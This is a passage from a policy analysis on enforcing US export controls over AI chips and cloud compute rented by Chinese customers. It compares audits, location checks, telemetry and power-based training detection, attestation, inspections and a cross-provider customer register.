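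The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, and it could choose between technical location checks and inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text mentions "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so owners would have time to move chips around. The department could correct this in its rules.

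The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill that March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's own technical staff had told him, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to it. Researchers have built a basic prototype on H100s and Nvidia is developing its own version, so the remaining doubts concern security and scale more than feasibility.

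In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence act. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text. Even if that text includes the Chip Security Act, the act deals with diverted chips and would not show BIS who is renting chips that have not been diverted.

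### Measuring how much a customer uses

The provider's allocation and billing records are the best evidence of how much computing power a customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald propose *compute provisioning audits*, in which an auditor uses these records to calculate:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 700 H100s for 90 days and achieves half their peak speed performs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If it does the same with each of ten providers, the total reaches 70%.

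The November rule's threshold ignores how long a customer uses the chips, so an auditor only has to count the chips allocated to Chinese customers and multiply by each chip's rating. The number of operations would matter if BIS wrote a limit on it into a licence, for example by letting a provider sell a Chinese customer a fixed amount of computing per year.

A dishonest provider can falsify its records, but it would have to make them agree with its bank statements and electricity use. Suppose a site in Johor reports that Chinese customers use 400 of its 1,000 H100s and that the other 600 are idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centre power use, puts an idle cluster's power draw at 20% to 25% of its maximum. At 1.3 kilowatts per busy H100, the servers should use about 700 kilowatts, excluding cooling. If the meter shows 1,300, somebody is using the other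 600 chips. The auditor can then ask who is using them, which the meter does not show.

The provider can also check for training runs by using network equipment to measure how much data leaves the building, without reading the contents. A training run sends little data out, while a service that answers users' questions sends a steady flow.

### Telling what the chips are doing

In training, after each prediction, the chips run a backward pass through the model to work out the corrections. This takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Thousands of chips also work through these steps together, pausing to exchange results about once a second. In 2026, several researchers tested whether an outsider could recognise training from such physical traces.

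Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded *telemetry*, the data that Nvidia chips produce about their own power draw, temperature, memory use and so on. They took nine readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation and video rendering. A program trained on these records distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

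The researchers then tried to fool their own program in five rounds, disguising training as other work and improving the program after each round. The program recognised every disguise it had already seen. It averaged about 95% against new kinds of disguise, but between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied how it worked. Disguises spread over several chips were the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the largest test machines had only eight.

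The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If a provider checked 10,000 such jobs a month, each of them once, it would get about 300 false alarms. It could set a stricter limit to reduce them, but would miss more training.

Telemetry readings are useful only if the verifier can trust them. An honest provider can use them to check on its customers, since a tenant controls its own programs but not the provider's machines, but a dishonest provider can invent them. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would have to sign the readings and protect them from tampering, and that the monitoring program would have to be protected too.

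An auditor can also take measurements from outside the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The probe sampled the current ten million times a second, and a program separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the brief step in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

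In 680 further recordings, the researchers tested four ways of disguising training. They trained the detection program on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the other between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule written for that disguise raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a five-month run to between seven and sixteen months. However, the experiment used a single chip, and an auditor would need access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site.

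In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a less intrusive method, a single power meter on a whole building, would be enough to detect AI training. They had no recordings from a large data centre, so they simulated its power use. Their program follows the regular rhythm of a training run even as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

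These results are promising but come from simulated power and small machines. Real buildings contain other equipment with regular cycles, which could set off false alarms. Someone should test such a meter at a working data centre before BIS relies on one.

None of these methods can yet confirm that a customer qualifies for the recommender exemption, because the experiments sorted jobs only into training, inference and other work, with no separate category for recommenders. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which might produce a recognisable pattern of memory use. Newer ones are increasingly designed like language models, so that pattern may not last.

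Detecting training would be more useful for licensing. BIS could allow a provider to run finished models for a Chinese customer but not to train new ones. Without some form of measurement, nobody could tell whether the customer complied. However, training is becoming harder to distinguish from inference because it now includes long stretches in which a model generates text to learn from.

### Signed reports that hide the customer's data

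*Attestation* uses cryptography to prove claims about hardware and software. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of its internal software and settings, and signs it with its secret key. A checking service compares the fingerprint with correct values that the manufacturer publishes. Intel describes a system in which its own service checks the server's main processor and Nvidia's checks the AI chip. Fleet Intelligence runs Nvidia's check daily or on request and reports a pass or a fail.

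Customers use attestation mainly for *confidential computing*, in which the hardware protects a customer's program and data so that even the provider's staff cannot read them. Before sending anything, the customer asks for a signed report to confirm that the protection is on. Confidential computing makes a regulator's task harder in one way, since a provider cannot inspect a protected job even if it suspects a breach. The provider can still count the customer's chips and measure their electricity use.

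The same technique could also help regulators. Suppose a Chinese shopping site wants to rent 2,000 H100s abroad for its recommender system. An independent auditor could examine the program once and record its fingerprint. The hardware would then send a signed report each day confirming that those chips had run that program and nothing else. BIS would learn that the exemption applied without seeing the site's customers, prices or model.

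Auditors are unlikely to be able to verify customers' programs by fingerprint soon. Nvidia's current reports cover the chip's own software and settings, not the program the customer runs on it. Developers change their programs constantly, so the auditor would have to keep approving new versions. General training software can train almost any model, so the fingerprint would also have to cover the model's design. A simpler arrangement would use protected telemetry to report only the number of chips and the kind of work. According to Avellar and Grunewald, G42 is developing its own assurance framework to make the use of its computing power more transparent, but a system that a provider designs for itself will need outside testing.

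Attestation also doesn't identify the customer, so someone still has to read the provider's files.

### Inspections, and who would carry them out

An inspector can establish that chips exist without looking at all of them. If a share f of a site's chips is missing and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 30 will find at least one missing 96% of the time. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same confidence. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the machines work and checking the identity of everyone present against a list sent in advance. In the Supermicro case, a defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during one inspection.

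BIS could also send owners a list of serial numbers and give them 24 to 48 hours to ship the matching chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. Data centres routinely replace chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100s and H100s a year because of faults. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but the CSET researchers conclude that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. An owner could send a different chip with the right number on it, so the embassy would need staff and equipment to tell the difference. BIS would also not learn who was renting the chips.

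American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known inspection system, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments consent by treaty and declare what material they have. Inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency aims to be able to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month.

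BIS has set a quantity of 758 H100s but no time limit. A yearly audit would be far too slow, because the largest clusters can train a model in days or weeks. Audits must therefore be combined with frequent reports from providers, such as a monthly count of the chips that Chinese customers use, which an auditor could later check against the logs.

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on a broader range of information about each country, and many governments have accepted visits to other places at 24 hours' notice. The equivalent for chips is to compare the number a company has imported with the size of its data centres, as Bloomberg did with Megaspeed. Inspecting only the sites on a provider's own list would repeat the IAEA's mistake.

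The comparison fails politically because Malaysia accepts nuclear inspectors under a treaty that almost every country has joined, whereas a single foreign government sets the chip rules. Washington could make each export licence conditional on the provider agreeing to inspections, but it would still need the host government's permission to send officials. The law that Malaysia is considering could solve this if Malaysian officials carried out the inspections and shared the results.

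Private auditors could do much of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit companies to check customer files, inventories and allocation records, though no such system exists yet. If two auditors each spent ten working days on a site at $2,000 a day, the audit would cost $40,000, or 0.3% of the yearly rent from one contract just above the threshold. Auditing all 85 large data centres that the *New York Times* counted in Southeast Asia once a year would cost $3.4 million.

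Who pays auditors affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired the people who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A provider that depends on one large Chinese tenant has at least as much reason as those factories to choose a lenient auditor. BIS or the host government should therefore assign the auditors and pay them with fees collected from providers.

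### A register of customers across providers

Audits of single sites would miss a company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers. One remedy is to lower the threshold for monitoring. Tang and Tran report that it might have to be ten times lower to catch a customer who splits its work ten ways, and that this would bring more researchers and start-ups under scrutiny. A tenth of the present threshold of 750 H100s is 75. Renting that many for a year costs about $1.3 million at two dollars per chip-hour, so few university researchers would reach the lower threshold, though a well-funded start-up might.

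A shared register would serve the same purpose with less monitoring. Each provider would report any customer above 75 H100s, giving the customer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates. The register's keeper would add up the figures and alert BIS only when a total passed the threshold, without needing to know what anybody was computing. To protect commercial secrets further, providers could encode company names so that the keeper could match them without reading them. The encoding would need a secret key that the keeper does not have, because otherwise the keeper could encode every name in a public company register and look for matches.

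Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar exchange, modelled on the one American banks use. A register would not be enough on its own, because the present rule lets a customer rent below the threshold from each of ten unconnected providers. BIS would first have to limit each customer's total across providers. A company that signed through ten front companies would also appear in the register as ten small customers unless ownership checks linked them.

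### Which methods to use first

Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks, inspections and return requests as highly effective, and audits of customer files and computing power as only moderately effective. These ratings are their own judgements, made mainly with diverted chips in mind. The ranking changes when the aim is to enforce the rule on rentals.

| Order for rentals | What it proves | Cost | Readiness | Intrusion |
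|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent audit of customer files and chip allocation | Who rents, and how many chips | About $40,000 per site in the example above | About a year, once auditors are accredited | Medium: outsiders read business records |
| 2. Register across providers | One customer's total | Low for each provider | Needs a new limit and changes to confidentiality rules | Medium: a central body holds customer data |
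| 3. Location checks by signal delay | That the chips are not in China | Up to $12.5 million a year worldwide | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia is developing a version for newer chips | Low |
| 4. Surprise inspections | That declared chips exist and work | High: travel and trained staff | In use, but rare | High |
| 5. Protected telemetry from the chips | Whether a job is training | Low to run, but expensive to secure | Tested on up to eight chips; needs new safeguards | Medium |
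| 6. Power meter on the building | Whether somebody is training on site | Low | Simulated only | Low |

The audit comes first because it links the two facts that decide whether a provider needs a licence. Without it, the other methods can produce accurate numbers about the wrong company. It needs no new hardware and can begin with the few sites large enough to host a cluster like ByteDance's. Location checks would come first if the aim were to stop smuggling, and they are cheap enough for BIS to introduce anyway. They matter more now that providers who have lost Chinese tenants can earn more by selling their servers to smugglers.

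Protected telemetry and power meters come last because they are unproven at scale. However, they could eventually show what a customer runs, which audits are worst at establishing.

### The objections

Customers might fear that monitoring will expose their secrets. Rahman and Tajdari answer that readings such as temperature and power draw reveal nothing about the data or the model. That is reasonable for readings taken once a second, but finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers worked out a model's design and parameters from physical signals, and even reconstructed users' text. An auditor's probe that samples millions of times a second could therefore be used to spy on customers. The safest arrangement would be to keep raw recordings at the site, delete them quickly and send out only the result, such as "inference, 512 chips".

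Another concern is that any new function gives hackers a way in or gives Washington a hidden way to disable chips. Nvidia says its program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act would prohibit features that weaken security or disable chips without due process. A location check needs only a short signed reply, so engineers can keep it separate from anything that controls the chip. The signing key still has to stay secret, and a flaw in software on millions of chips would be serious, so outside experts should test the software before BIS makes it compulsory.

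Trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody will deploy an optional system widely enough to provide that proof. The government could avoid the problem by first requiring the technology on new Blackwell shipments to the five countries to which exports now need licences.

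Host governments may object to an American agency tracking equipment and reading customer files on their territory, but they have less reason to object if they run the system themselves. Malaysia could operate the landmark servers, keep the register and choose the auditors, then pass on only the cases that exceed the threshold. If a chip in Johor stopped responding, both governments would have a serial number to investigate, which would give Malaysia the evidence its trade minister has asked for. Washington would have to accept that Malaysian officials might be slower or more lenient than its own.

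The last objection is that buyers will stop trusting American chips. In July 2025, after US lawmakers had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Tang and Tran warn that each layer of monitoring gives buyers another reason to invest in computing power that foreign governments cannot monitor. For now, buyers in Southeast Asia have no comparable alternative supplier. Published source code and independent tests would reassure some of them.
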